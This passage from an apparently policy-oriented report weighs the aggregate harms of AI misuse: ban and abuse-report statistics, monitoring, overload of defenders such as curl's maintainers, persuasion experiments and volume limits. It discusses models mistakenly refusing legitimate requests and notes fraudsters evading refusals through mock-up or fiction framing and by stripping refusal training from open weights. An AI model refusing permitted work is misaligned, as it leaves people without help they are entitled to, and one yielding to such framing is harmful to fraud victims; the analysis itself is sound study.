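Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) describes a method for assessing harms of any size. It distinguishes five kinds of impact: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and individual autonomy (people's freedom to make their own decisions). A fake nude picture of a schoolgirl would count as psychological harm, and also as a loss of autonomy if it led her to delete her social media accounts.

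For each kind of impact, Anthropic considers seven factors: likelihood, scale, the people affected, duration, causality, the technology's contribution, and how feasible it is to reduce the harm. These cover most of what the break-even calculation needs. Likelihood and scale help to determine expected harm, while causality and the technology's contribution help to determine the share of harm that AI causes. Duration is one of the things researchers would need to convert a count of fake images into lost years of health.

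Anthropic hasn't published estimates for these factors or explained how it weighs them against each other, so two employees could use the same list and disagree about whether a million small thefts matter more than a slight chance of a large attack. The method also sets no score at which Anthropic must act.

While developing computer use, which lets its model Claude operate software on a screen, Anthropic considered how people might use it for phishing or for fraud through banking software. It then set stricter enforcement thresholds and adopted hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. This method suits high-volume misuse well because many messages together can reveal a fraud that no single message would.

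### What the published numbers show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for late 2024, and the number fell before this rise.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
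| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic doesn't break its bans down by reason, so the eightfold jump in 2026 doesn't show that abuse rose by as much. The total can include people who broke the terms of service in other ways or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic would have closed 114,000 fraudulent accounts if 1 per cent of the bans were for fraud, and 2.3 million if 20 per cent were. The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, which suggests that Anthropic also banned more people who had done nothing wrong.

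The figures on child safety depend just as much on how material is detected and counted. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) described using hash-matching to find known abuse images and reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC. For the next six months, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned classifiers, and the number rose to 5,005. Better detection could explain much of that increase. Anthropic then switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, and it made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026.

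About 84 per cent of those reports came from matches with known files. Claude can't generate pictures or videos of people, so the reports mostly reflect what users uploaded and are poor evidence of harm that AI caused. Users can still misuse Claude in other ways, for example by having it write code for a tool that makes such pictures.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months, more than eight times Anthropic's figure. This doesn't show that OpenAI had eight times as many offenders, because its products differ from Anthropic's and it says it may file several reports about the same user or file. OpenAI's main transparency page gives no total for closed accounts or appeals, so readers can't use it to compare the two companies' bans even roughly.

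### What the numbers leave out

A count of closed accounts doesn't show how many abusive accounts stayed open. A company that reports closing 10,000 fraud accounts missed about 1,100 if it caught nine in ten, but 90,000 if it caught one in ten.

There is some evidence that companies miss a great deal of misuse. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT every day, and much of what they did with it would look like ordinary office work to a classifier. The interviews don't show how often OpenAI closed their accounts, but any closures evidently didn't keep the workers away for long.

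Offenders who return also distort the count. A gang that opens a new account after each ban could be behind 50 closures in a year and lose barely a day's work. The count doesn't reflect how long each account was active, either. If the gang sends 1,000 messages a day, an account closed after an hour does little damage and one closed after three months has sent 90,000 messages, but each adds one to the total.

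The company also sees little of the harm. It may see a message about an investment but not the bank transfer that follows, so it can't tell from its records alone what share of the harm AI caused.

A company could fill the first of these gaps by checking a random sample of conversations. If reviewers found 50 cases of fraud in 100,000 conversations, and the service handled a billion a year, the company would estimate 500,000 fraudulent conversations a year, with a sampling error of about 140,000 either way. Reviewers would still miss fraud that looks like ordinary work, and reading users' conversations intrudes on their privacy. But repeating the exercise each year would let the company see whether abuse was growing, which it can't tell from the number of bans.

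### How strong each set of rules is

The table compares the two regimes at OpenAI and Anthropic on five points.

| | Frontier safety framework | Usage policy and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gate before release | OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards for models above a threshold; Anthropic commits to delay only in some competitive situations | Tests before release, with no stated result that would block it |
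| Stated limit | Capability thresholds | Bans on particular uses, but no limit on the total amount of abuse |
| Outside review | Anthropic requires it in some cases; OpenAI may seek it | Anthropic pays outside experts to test for violations |
| Published risk judgement | Anthropic publishes one every three to six months; OpenAI reports on major models | Counts of bans and reports, with no judgement of the harm that remains |
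| Power to stop a launch | Named senior people decide, with some board oversight | No separate power stated |

Anthropic does a good deal of testing for lesser harms. Its teams try to make models help with fraud or incite violence, and outside experts test policies on subjects such as child safety and extremism. Anthropic used advice from Thorn, a child-protection group, to improve its classifiers and train later models. It usually releases new models first to employees, then to selected customers, and then to everyone. These steps probably prevent some abuse, but Anthropic has not set a failure rate for any of them at which it promises to delay a release.

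The usage regime is weakest in how little reasoning it requires Anthropic to publish. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must state how much catastrophic risk remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It doesn't have to publish the same reasoning about fraud. For example, the company might have to decide whether a cheaper model's benefits to honest customers outweighed an extra $50 million a year in thefts, and outsiders might never learn that it had considered the question.

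Anthropic also has a stricter procedure for the "weaker models would do" argument when it concerns catastrophes. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its competitors. The policy would not require this approval if a team used the same argument to tolerate fraud.

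OpenAI's leadership decides whether to launch a model. An internal committee reviews test results and safeguards, but the leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The decision-makers at either company could delay a model because people might use it for fraud, but the frameworks don't require them to consider that risk.

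The frameworks' advantage is easy to exaggerate. Both companies make the final decision themselves. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The yearly check it commissions covers whether it followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

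Even so, the frameworks have led to action before anyone was hurt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only preliminary test results for Astra when it paused any work on the model that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. By contrast, X restricted Grok's image feature only after the chatbot had posted well over a million sexualised images of women.

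### Why monitoring suits high-volume misuse

Extending companies' capability tests to fraud would not be enough, because the number of messages people send, the price they pay and the number of accounts they open are unknown until a model is in use. OpenAI already prefers to monitor for influence operations rather than test for them in advance.

Monitoring also lets a company close a fraudster's account and leave everyone else's open, whereas delaying a release affects honest users too. The company can respond to a new kind of scam within hours, without first writing a threat model or amending a framework. Because it sees many accounts at once, it can find gangs that no victim or local police force could identify.

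A company that relies on monitoring can set itself a limit based on measured use instead of a model's ability. It could estimate the amount of fraud on its service from random samples each quarter, and promise to restrict a feature or add identity checks if the estimate passed a published figure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar rule for models covered by EU law. If the way people use a model materially increases its risk, OpenAI reassesses it and updates its safety report as appropriate. That duty covers only systemic risks as the framework defines them, not ordinary fraud.

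Monitoring also works only if the company is willing to act on what it sees. X could see every public image Grok posted, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the images continued for days.

### Where the developer cannot watch

With an open-weight model, there is no account to close, and the developer never sees the requests. Of the steps described above, only the written rules and the training to refuse remain, and a fraudster can ignore the rules and often remove the refusal training.

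Enforcement is also harder when people misuse a model through another company's product. A dating app might use a model to help its members write better messages, and a romance scammer could use the model through the app. The model's developer would see harmless requests from a respectable company and might not know which ones came from the same member. If it discovered the fraud, closing the company's account would also cut off every honest member, so it would have to rely on the app to find the scammer.

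Companies can get Claude through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. Anthropic uses hash-matching on its own services and classifiers for new abuse images on Claude.ai, while its cloud partners run their own detection systems. Anthropic's child-safety figures therefore can't be treated as a total for all use of Claude.

Some customers also arrange for the developer not to store their conversations. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want this. An automated filter may still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't later look for a pattern across thousands of messages that the developer didn't store.

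These blind spots reduce what enforcement can achieve, even if the detection systems are good. In the previous section, the share of harm prevented by blocking a group of criminals was 1 − d × e, where d is the fraction who switch and e is how much harm they do afterwards compared with before. Here d should also include those who open a new account with the same company. If the developer can watch only a share v of the misuse and catches a share c of that, the share of all harm prevented is:

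v × c × (1 − d × e)

Suppose the developer can watch 60 per cent of the misuse and catches half of what it watches. Enforcement would then prevent about 4 per cent of the harm from the gangs in the earlier example, which mostly switched to a slightly worse model, and about 25 per cent of the harm from casual makers of fake images, most of whom gave up. The inputs are invented, but catching all the misuse it can watch would only double these results, to about 9 and 50 per cent. To protect most victims of organised fraud, even a perfect trust and safety team would need help from organisations that can see the rest of the crime, such as banks and telephone companies.

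## When do many small harms break a shared system?

Multiplying severity by count gives the total harm only if the ten-thousandth fake message does as much harm as the first, and harms only its recipient. This is roughly true at low volumes. At higher volumes, each extra incident can also harm people who were not attacked, because they rely on the same staff or means of communication as the victims. The break-even calculation leaves out this harm, so it can understate the total.

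The extra harm can come from defender saturation, when reports or attacks arrive faster than defenders can handle them. It can also come from channel collapse, when people abandon a communication channel because too much of what they receive through it is false or worthless.

### When reports outrun the staff

An office that handles fraud reports around the clock receives an average of λ reports a day, and its staff can handle μ a day. If λ is greater than μ, the backlog grows by an average of λ − μ reports a day, without limit.

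Delays start before that point because reports arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, a report takes an average of 1 / (μ − λ) from arrival to completion. The table applies this formula to an office that can handle 1,000 reports a day.

| Reports a day | Reports in the office | Time to deal with a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9 on average | 14 minutes |
| 990 | 99 on average | 2.4 hours |
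| 1,200, after 30 days | 6,000 | 6 days |
| 1,200, after a year | 73,000 | 73 days |

Suppose the first 900 reports are genuine and the other 300 are fakes that each waste $5 of staff time. Multiplying severity by count gives a harm of $1,500 a day. But after a month, genuine victims wait six days, and by then their money has usually gone abroad. If a quick response would have saved each of them an average of $100, the delay costs them a total of $90,000 a day, 60 times as much as the wasted staff time.

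The office could throw reports away instead of letting them pile up, but it would then leave one in six unread. If the staff can't tell in advance which reports are genuine, the unread ones would include 150 genuine reports a day.

The delays also continue after the surge ends. If reports fall back to 900 a day after a month at 1,200, the staff can clear only 100 old ones a day, so the backlog takes another 60 days to disappear. The delay would be the same if the extra 300 reports a day were honest.

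### When people stop answering

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, to explain how bad goods can drive out good ones. The seller knows whether a car is good, but the buyer doesn't. If half the cars are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $2,000, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay about $6,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they won't sell, so only lemons remain on sale and the price falls to $2,000.

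Someone deciding whether to open a message has a similar problem, but pays in time and risk. Let B be the benefit of a genuine message, c the cost of reading any message, L the average loss from a fake one, and g the share that are genuine. Opening a message is worthwhile if:

g > (c + L) / (B + L)

In the report's running example of a fraud operation, one recipient in a thousand pays $500, so L is 50 cents. If a genuine message is worth $2 and reading any message takes 10 cents' worth of the recipient's time, the break-even share of genuine messages is 24 per cent. A person who gets 100 genuine messages should therefore stop opening messages once there are more than about 317 fakes.

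Until then, each fake costs the reader 60 cents, so the total harm is 60 cents times the number of fakes. At the break-even point, the fakes have cancelled the whole benefit of the genuine messages, so the reader loses nothing more by giving up. The clinics, schools and relatives who sent those messages do lose when the reader gives up. If each message was worth $3 to its sender, one more fake adds $300 to the total. Any fakes after that do this reader no further harm, because the reader no longer opens them.

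Real people give up on a channel at different points, so it usually declines gradually. Akerlof's spiral begins when genuine senders react. A clinic that finds fewer patients reading its texts may move its reminders to an app, which lowers the genuine share of texts and leads more patients to ignore them. Telephone calls have partly followed this pattern, since many people don't answer unknown numbers. They did so before generative AI, and they still answer calls from people they know.

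### The curl project

The best-documented case of overload is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with about 30 billion installations. A small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, maintains it. From 2019 the project offered a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a real security flaw. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), it paid over $100,000 for 87 flaws, or about $1,150 each.

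If a successful report pays about $1,150, an expert who spends $500 worth of time on one needs a 43 per cent chance of success to break even. Someone who has a language model write one for a dollar needs only about a 1 in 1,150 chance.

Most reports had always been wrong. An earlier tally, *curl bug-bounty stats*, found that 15.4 per cent described real security flaws, 19.4 per cent described ordinary bugs, and nearly all the rest described neither. The team could cope because bad reports were usually easy to recognise, but AI made them look better. In December 2023, Stenberg read the relevant code three times and questioned the reporter for hours before concluding that the flaw described in one neatly written report didn't exist.

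In 2025, fewer than 5 per cent of reports identified real flaws, so the team had to read more than 20 on average to find one, up from six or seven. By early May, it had received 32 reports that year and confirmed only two. Six of the 32 were obvious "AI slop", according to Stenberg's newsletter of 9 May 2025. In one week that December, the team received 12 reports through HackerOne, the platform that ran the bounty, and confirmed none. Stenberg wrote in his 20 December newsletter that he felt he had done nothing but deal with reports all week.

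The team tried milder defences first. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough, and the project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

Some other projects didn't have the same trouble. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to comparable programmes, such as those for Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Reports to curl dropped after its bounty ended, but the project had also changed reporting platforms, so the end of the bounty may not have been the only reason.

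The problem changed after curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, when most reports became very good. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. According to etn.se's *New problem*, he attributes the trend mainly to better tools.

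By the middle of the year, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports had also become more reliable, which added to the maintainers' overload because a false report needs only a rebuttal, while a true one needs a fix, a test, a history of the flaw and a public notice.

The team stopped accepting security reports for the whole of July. In a post on the results, Stenberg says the maintainers rested and returned to work that the reports had left them no time for, and that no emergency arose. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. In September, a researcher at Anthropic reported a serious flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and began work on releasing a fix early. A report sent on 1 July would have had to wait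 a month.

In October the project began handling less serious flaws in public so that more people could help. It accepted that attackers would learn of those flaws before users had a fix, which puts people who never sent or received a report at extra risk.

In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 supposed security flaws at once. Stenberg reports that the team accepted five as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The team had become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, so the 11 per cent acceptance rate isn't directly comparable with earlier ones. The project had asked for this scan, and much of the year's surge in reports came from people trying to help. The case is therefore strong evidence that AI can overwhelm defenders, but only some of it is evidence of misuse.

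### Publishers, courts and hotlines

The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to new stories in February 2023, after its editor counted about 500 machine-written submissions that month alongside about 700 from human writers. Until it reopened in March, writers who had never used AI couldn't submit their work either.

In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before formal publication, stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It said it made the change because the number of such papers was growing and language models had made them quick to write. The rule reduces the work for its volunteer moderators, but it also delays good review articles by unknown researchers.

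The evidence from courts and hotlines is weaker. Lawyers have filed documents citing cases that a model invented, and a New York judge fined two of them and their firm $5,000 in 2023. Judges and opposing lawyers waste time checking such citations, but that doesn't show that a court's backlog has grown. Similarly, the 1.1 million reports from Amazon's data scans, described earlier, don't prove that child-protection staff at NCMEC fell behind. To show that they did, researchers would need to know how long other reports waited before and after the increase.

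### From overload to collapse

Discussions of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, usually concern a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another, "accumulative" route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Small harms can break a shared system in four stages. A small disturbance occurs, its effects spread through connected systems, the effects amplify one another, and the whole system passes a tipping point. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040, where manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment together weaken political and economic institutions. For example, a population that no longer trusts any source of news would find it harder to agree on a response to an economic crisis.

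If this is right, small harms raise the probability of a catastrophe, so the break-even calculation shouldn't weigh one against the other as if they were separate. For instance, if a year of AI-assisted fraud raised the chance of a $50 trillion collapse by one in a million, that would add $50 million to the fraud's expected harm. Nobody has a reliable figure for that increase, and Kasirzadeh leaves finding the tipping points to other work.

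*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a more specific danger, groups of AI agents that work together by imitating how people behave in online communities. Say 1,000 residents comment on a building plan and 400 of them oppose it. If someone adds 500 fake residents who all object, opposition rises from 40 to 60 per cent. No single comment does measurable harm, but the council may misjudge what people want. If it discovers the fakes, it may ignore all online comments, including those from the 1,000 real residents.

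Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated cheap machine-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by humans. This finding supports the first step of the argument but doesn't show that a swarm could change an election or a democracy. Schroeder and colleagues themselves describe the ultimate impact as "not predetermined".

The evidence is strongest for the early steps of both arguments:

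| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI makes plausible material very cheap | Direct, including the phishing experiment at about four cents per target |
| The material overloads those who must check it | Direct for curl and Clarkesworld |
| People who weren't targeted lose something | Direct for writers turned away; plausible for users of curl |
| The failure spreads to other institutions | Known from power grids and financial markets, but not seen in these cases |
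| Society can't recover | None |

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of AI harms to the build-up of greenhouse gases. The comparison is imperfect because people can clear a backlog and rebuild trust, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Curl's maintainers, for example, benefited greatly from a month's break. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries within a general decline, so the main dispute is whether damage arrives faster than institutions can repair it. The same question applies to the fraud office, but nobody has measured λ or μ for a society.

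### Why email survived

Without filters, spam would probably have made email unusable long ago. Spam has at times made up well over half of all messages, and sending it costs almost nothing. If 100 genuine messages arrive with 900 fakes, 10 per cent are genuine, which is below the 24 per cent at which the reader in the earlier example gives up. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the fakes lets 45 through, which raises the genuine share to 69 per cent.

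The filter has to catch a larger share of fakes as their number grows. With 9,000 fakes, the same filter would let 450 through, and the genuine share would fall to 18 per cent. It would have to catch about 96.5 per cent of them to keep this reader. The same applies to staff with a queue. The fraud office receives 900 genuine reports and its staff can handle 1,000 in total, so they must screen out two-thirds of the fakes if there are 300, but nearly 97 per cent if there are 3,000.

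Email providers have kept email usable despite spam because checking a message takes little computation and they can compare messages across millions of inboxes. They can block servers and links already used for spam. AI can word every message differently, which makes comparing texts less useful, but the spammer still needs a server to send from and usually a link or an account to receive money. The filters also do some harm. If one loses 1 per cent of genuine mail, both the senders and the intended readers of that mail are harmed, even if they never see any spam.

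Adaptation is most likely to succeed when checking a submission takes less effort than faking one. In the curl project, for example, about 200 automated test jobs run on each proposed code change before anyone on the team needs to look at it, and poor AI-written changes have caused little trouble. Claims about security flaws are much harder to test automatically, so the team asks for a script that demonstrates the flaw, which shifts more of the work to the person making the claim.

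Penalties help if the sender has something to lose. A lawyer who files invented cases risks a fine and damage to their reputation, while a banned bug reporter needs only a new email address to submit again. A small fee would discourage mass submissions, but Stenberg rejected the idea for curl because international payments are a burden and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

Filters and fees can't help much when genuine reports alone exceed capacity, as they threatened to at curl in 2026. The recipients then need more staff, faster tools or a narrower definition of what they will handle. A software project or a magazine can also close for a month while it makes those changes, but a fraud hotline can't without abandoning its callers.

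## What would restricting writing, persuasion and coding cost?

A bank warning its customers about fraud and a criminal impersonating that bank need almost the same letter. Both letters must be clear, polite, slightly urgent and free of mistakes, and sometimes only the telephone number differs. If a developer made its model write too badly to help the criminal, the bank would lose that help too, as would people writing job applications or complaints to a landlord. Limiting a model's ability to give detailed help with making a pathogen would affect far fewer legitimate users, because few people have an honest need for it. This difference is one of the better reasons for keeping fraud out of capability thresholds.

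### How much honest use is at stake

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to a Russian news report, ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The most detailed study of its use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), is a year older. It used a model to sort about 1.1 million messages by topic, without any person reading them. Consumer accounts were then sending about 2.6 billion messages a day. Writing made up 24 per cent of them, or roughly 630 million a day, and 40 per cent of messages about work.

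In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they supplied. The scam-compound workers described earlier mostly used it to polish and translate messages, so a limit aimed at them would also restrict the most common kind of honest writing request.

Programming accounted for 4.2 per cent of messages, or about 110 million a day, but this understates its importance because many programmers use other tools. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which continues the research, excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and says it probably under-represents business and technical use. More than 35 million people a week use Codex or a related product, ChatGPT Work, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

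Writing remains one of the main uses of ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different paper, which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, cites later worldwide figures from OpenAI of 21.5 per cent for writing and 8.5 per cent for technical help. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something, such as a text or a program.

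These studies can't show what share of requests is malicious. Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned accounts and deleted conversations, which probably removed much of the misuse.

### A hundred honest refusals for one malicious request

A developer can leave the model's abilities unchanged and try to block only malicious requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are malicious and the filter stops 99 of them. It also refuses 9,999 legitimate requests, or 101 for each malicious one it stops.

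This is a base-rate problem. When honest requests vastly outnumber malicious ones, even a small error rate produces more mistaken refusals than correct ones. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Malicious share | Malicious requests stopped | Honest requests refused | Honest refusals per malicious request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 10 |
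| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100%, by removing the ability | 100% | 9,999 |

Blocking one malicious request may still be worth a hundred mistaken refusals. If each mistaken refusal wastes 50 cents' worth of someone's time, 101 of them cost about $50. Suppose the malicious request would have led to $1,000 of fraud, and blocking it prevents 14.5 per cent of that harm, as in the earlier example of gangs that mostly switch to another model. The filter then prevents $145 of fraud. Removing the ability altogether would cost honest users about $5,000 for each malicious request.

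The 50-cent figure is an assumption, and some refusals cost far more. For example, a tenant with little English who has to answer an eviction notice today may have nobody else to ask.

### How often current models refuse by mistake

For its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic measured how often the model refused sensitive prompts that were appropriate to answer. The prompts covered seven languages and 16 policy areas. Opus 5 refused 0.09 per cent of them without standing instructions from the developer, and 0.47 per cent in the Claude.ai app, which adds such instructions. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, refused 0.59 per cent without the instructions and 1.54 per cent in the app.

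The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many mistaken refusals stricter behaviour would cause. In the app, Opus 5 gave harmful help on 1.5 per cent of harmful prompts, down from 3.7 per cent, while mistaken refusals rose about fivefold. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, the app's rates would mean about 48 honest requests refused for each malicious request stopped.

That figure is probably too high for requests in general, because the test used only sensitive subjects and a model has less reason to refuse an ordinary letter. But the test may also overstate how many malicious requests a model stops. Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role play. A fraudster can ask for a mock-up of a bank's payment reminder, and a model strict enough to refuse would also refuse a web designer who made the same request.

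A low average rate of mistaken refusals can hide a heavy burden on particular users. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier model, reports a rate of 0.23 per cent, with most of the mistaken refusals on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. A charity that helps trafficking victims could therefore often have legitimate requests refused, while most users never do.

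A low rate of mistaken refusals also means little by itself, because a model that never refuses anything would have a rate of zero. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts. Three models refused at most 1.3 per cent of the requests that any well-behaved model should decline, while eight others refused at least 95 per cent.

In coding, the trade-off affects people who defend computers. Anthropic reports that in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. For a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lets all users search source code for security flaws, which projects such as curl need to do. The company accepts that its filters will still block some harmless work while it tries to improve them.

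Better training can reduce how often models refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic says it cut unnecessary refusals by 45 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, while keeping strong safeguards against harmful content. These results come from the company's tests of its own models, so they are better evidence of the trade-off between refusals and safeguards than of how often customers are refused.

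### Persuasion is the hardest case

Models can now persuade people in text conversations better than professionals can, and honest causes depend on persuasion as much as criminals do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or a model, without being told which, and then rated it again.

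The models changed more minds than the elite debaters did, even though the debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation, helped to choose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
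| Professional fundraisers | 5.9 |

The models' lead seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

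In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected donations for Save the Children, then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give the charity. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. Over 1,000 conversations, the model would bring in £147 more than the fundraisers.

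A fake charity could hold the same conversation and give a different account number, and everything it said about hungry children might be true. A limit on persuasive ability would therefore reduce donations to Save the Children as well as to the impostor. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals. Such groups could hardly afford the £140 an hour that the researchers paid the fundraisers.

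The evidence for health campaigns is less direct, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test them and warn that the results may differ for decisions such as following public-health advice. They cite studies in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, which would be useful in a vaccination campaign. They also cite a study in which chatbots persuaded people to believe such theories.

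The participants had agreed to take part in a study and could give no more than £1, so the results may not carry over to larger sums or to people who never asked for the conversation. The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. The fading is more reassuring about elections than about fraud, because a fraudster may need only one payment, which he can collect before the effect wears off.

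Limiting models to the speed and length of human replies would remove their measured advantage over people in changing opinions, but every honest user would have to wait a minute and a half for 50 words. The slower model would still be as persuasive as a coached debater, and a gang could run hundreds of copies at once. Limiting the number of conversations would address this large-scale use more directly.

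### Limits on volume instead of ability

Mass fraud requires contacting many people, which most honest use doesn't. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent an average of fewer than four messages a day each. Some people send far more than that, but a limit of several hundred a day would probably affect few of them. It could affect businesses more. Sina (新浪网) reports that 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products, and many of them have good reasons to write to thousands of customers.

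Developers could use four kinds of measure aimed at volume, each of which puts a different burden on honest users.

| Measure | Cost to privacy | Cost to small users | Cost to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The company or a contractor handles documents that thieves could steal | A sole trader faces much the same paperwork as a large firm | People without papers, or who need anonymity, lose the service |
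| Limits on bulk sending | Senders who want an exemption may have to explain whom they write to | A local charity may wait longer for an exemption than a big retailer | Low for people who write a few letters |
| Account-level detection | The company stores and analyses conversations | A mistaken closure can stop a one-person business | Honest users lose accounts until an appeal succeeds |
| Tiered access | Applicants reveal their employer and purpose | Independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them | New and unknown users get fewer functions |

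Identity checks make it harder to replace a closed account. If OpenAI required them of everyone and 2 per cent of its 1.2 billion weekly users could not or would not comply, 24 million people would lose access. Checking only accounts above a certain volume of use would spare most of them. Gangs can buy other people's identities, so the checks would mainly raise their costs.

**Limits on bulk sending** depend on those checks. Suppose each account can write 1,000 personalised messages a day. A gang that wants to write 100,000 needs 100 accounts. If the company closes them every evening and each new identity costs $20, the gang pays $2,000 a day. That would deter a gang whose 100,000 messages fool one person and bring in $500, but not the fraud operation in the report's running example, which takes $50,000 from the same number of messages.

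**Account-level detection** makes better use of an imperfect filter. Suppose the company investigates an account only after the filter flags three of its 20 latest requests. If the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest requests and its errors are independent, about one honest account in 1,000 reaches three flags. A gang's account would almost certainly reach three even if the filter caught only half of its requests. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, the company would investigate about ten honest accounts for each malicious one, compared with 101 mistaken refusals in the earlier example.

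In practice, the filter's errors are not independent, because a novelist writing about a con artist or a bank employee preparing fraud training might trigger it every day. Losing an account is also worse than losing one answer, so a person should review the conversations before closing it, and that review further reduces the user's privacy.

**Tiered access** suits cybersecurity better than writing. Relatively few people need a model to build working attacks, and many of them have employers who can confirm their work. Almost everybody needs to write letters, so a company can't limit that help to approved professionals. It could instead set the tiers by quantity, so that anyone could get a good letter and only customers who want 100,000 different ones would be asked for identification.

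Even then, a fraudster could ask for one good letter and send 100,000 copies with ordinary software, and the AI company would see only one harmless request.

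## What does the Digital Services Act show about assessing aggregate harm?

A company whose platform carries 100,000 copies of a fraudulent letter can see much more of the fraud than a company whose model wrote the letter once. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including social networks, online shops and search engines, to assess the overall harm their services do. Lawmakers designed the act for platforms, but since August 2026 it has also covered at least part of ChatGPT.

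### What the law requires

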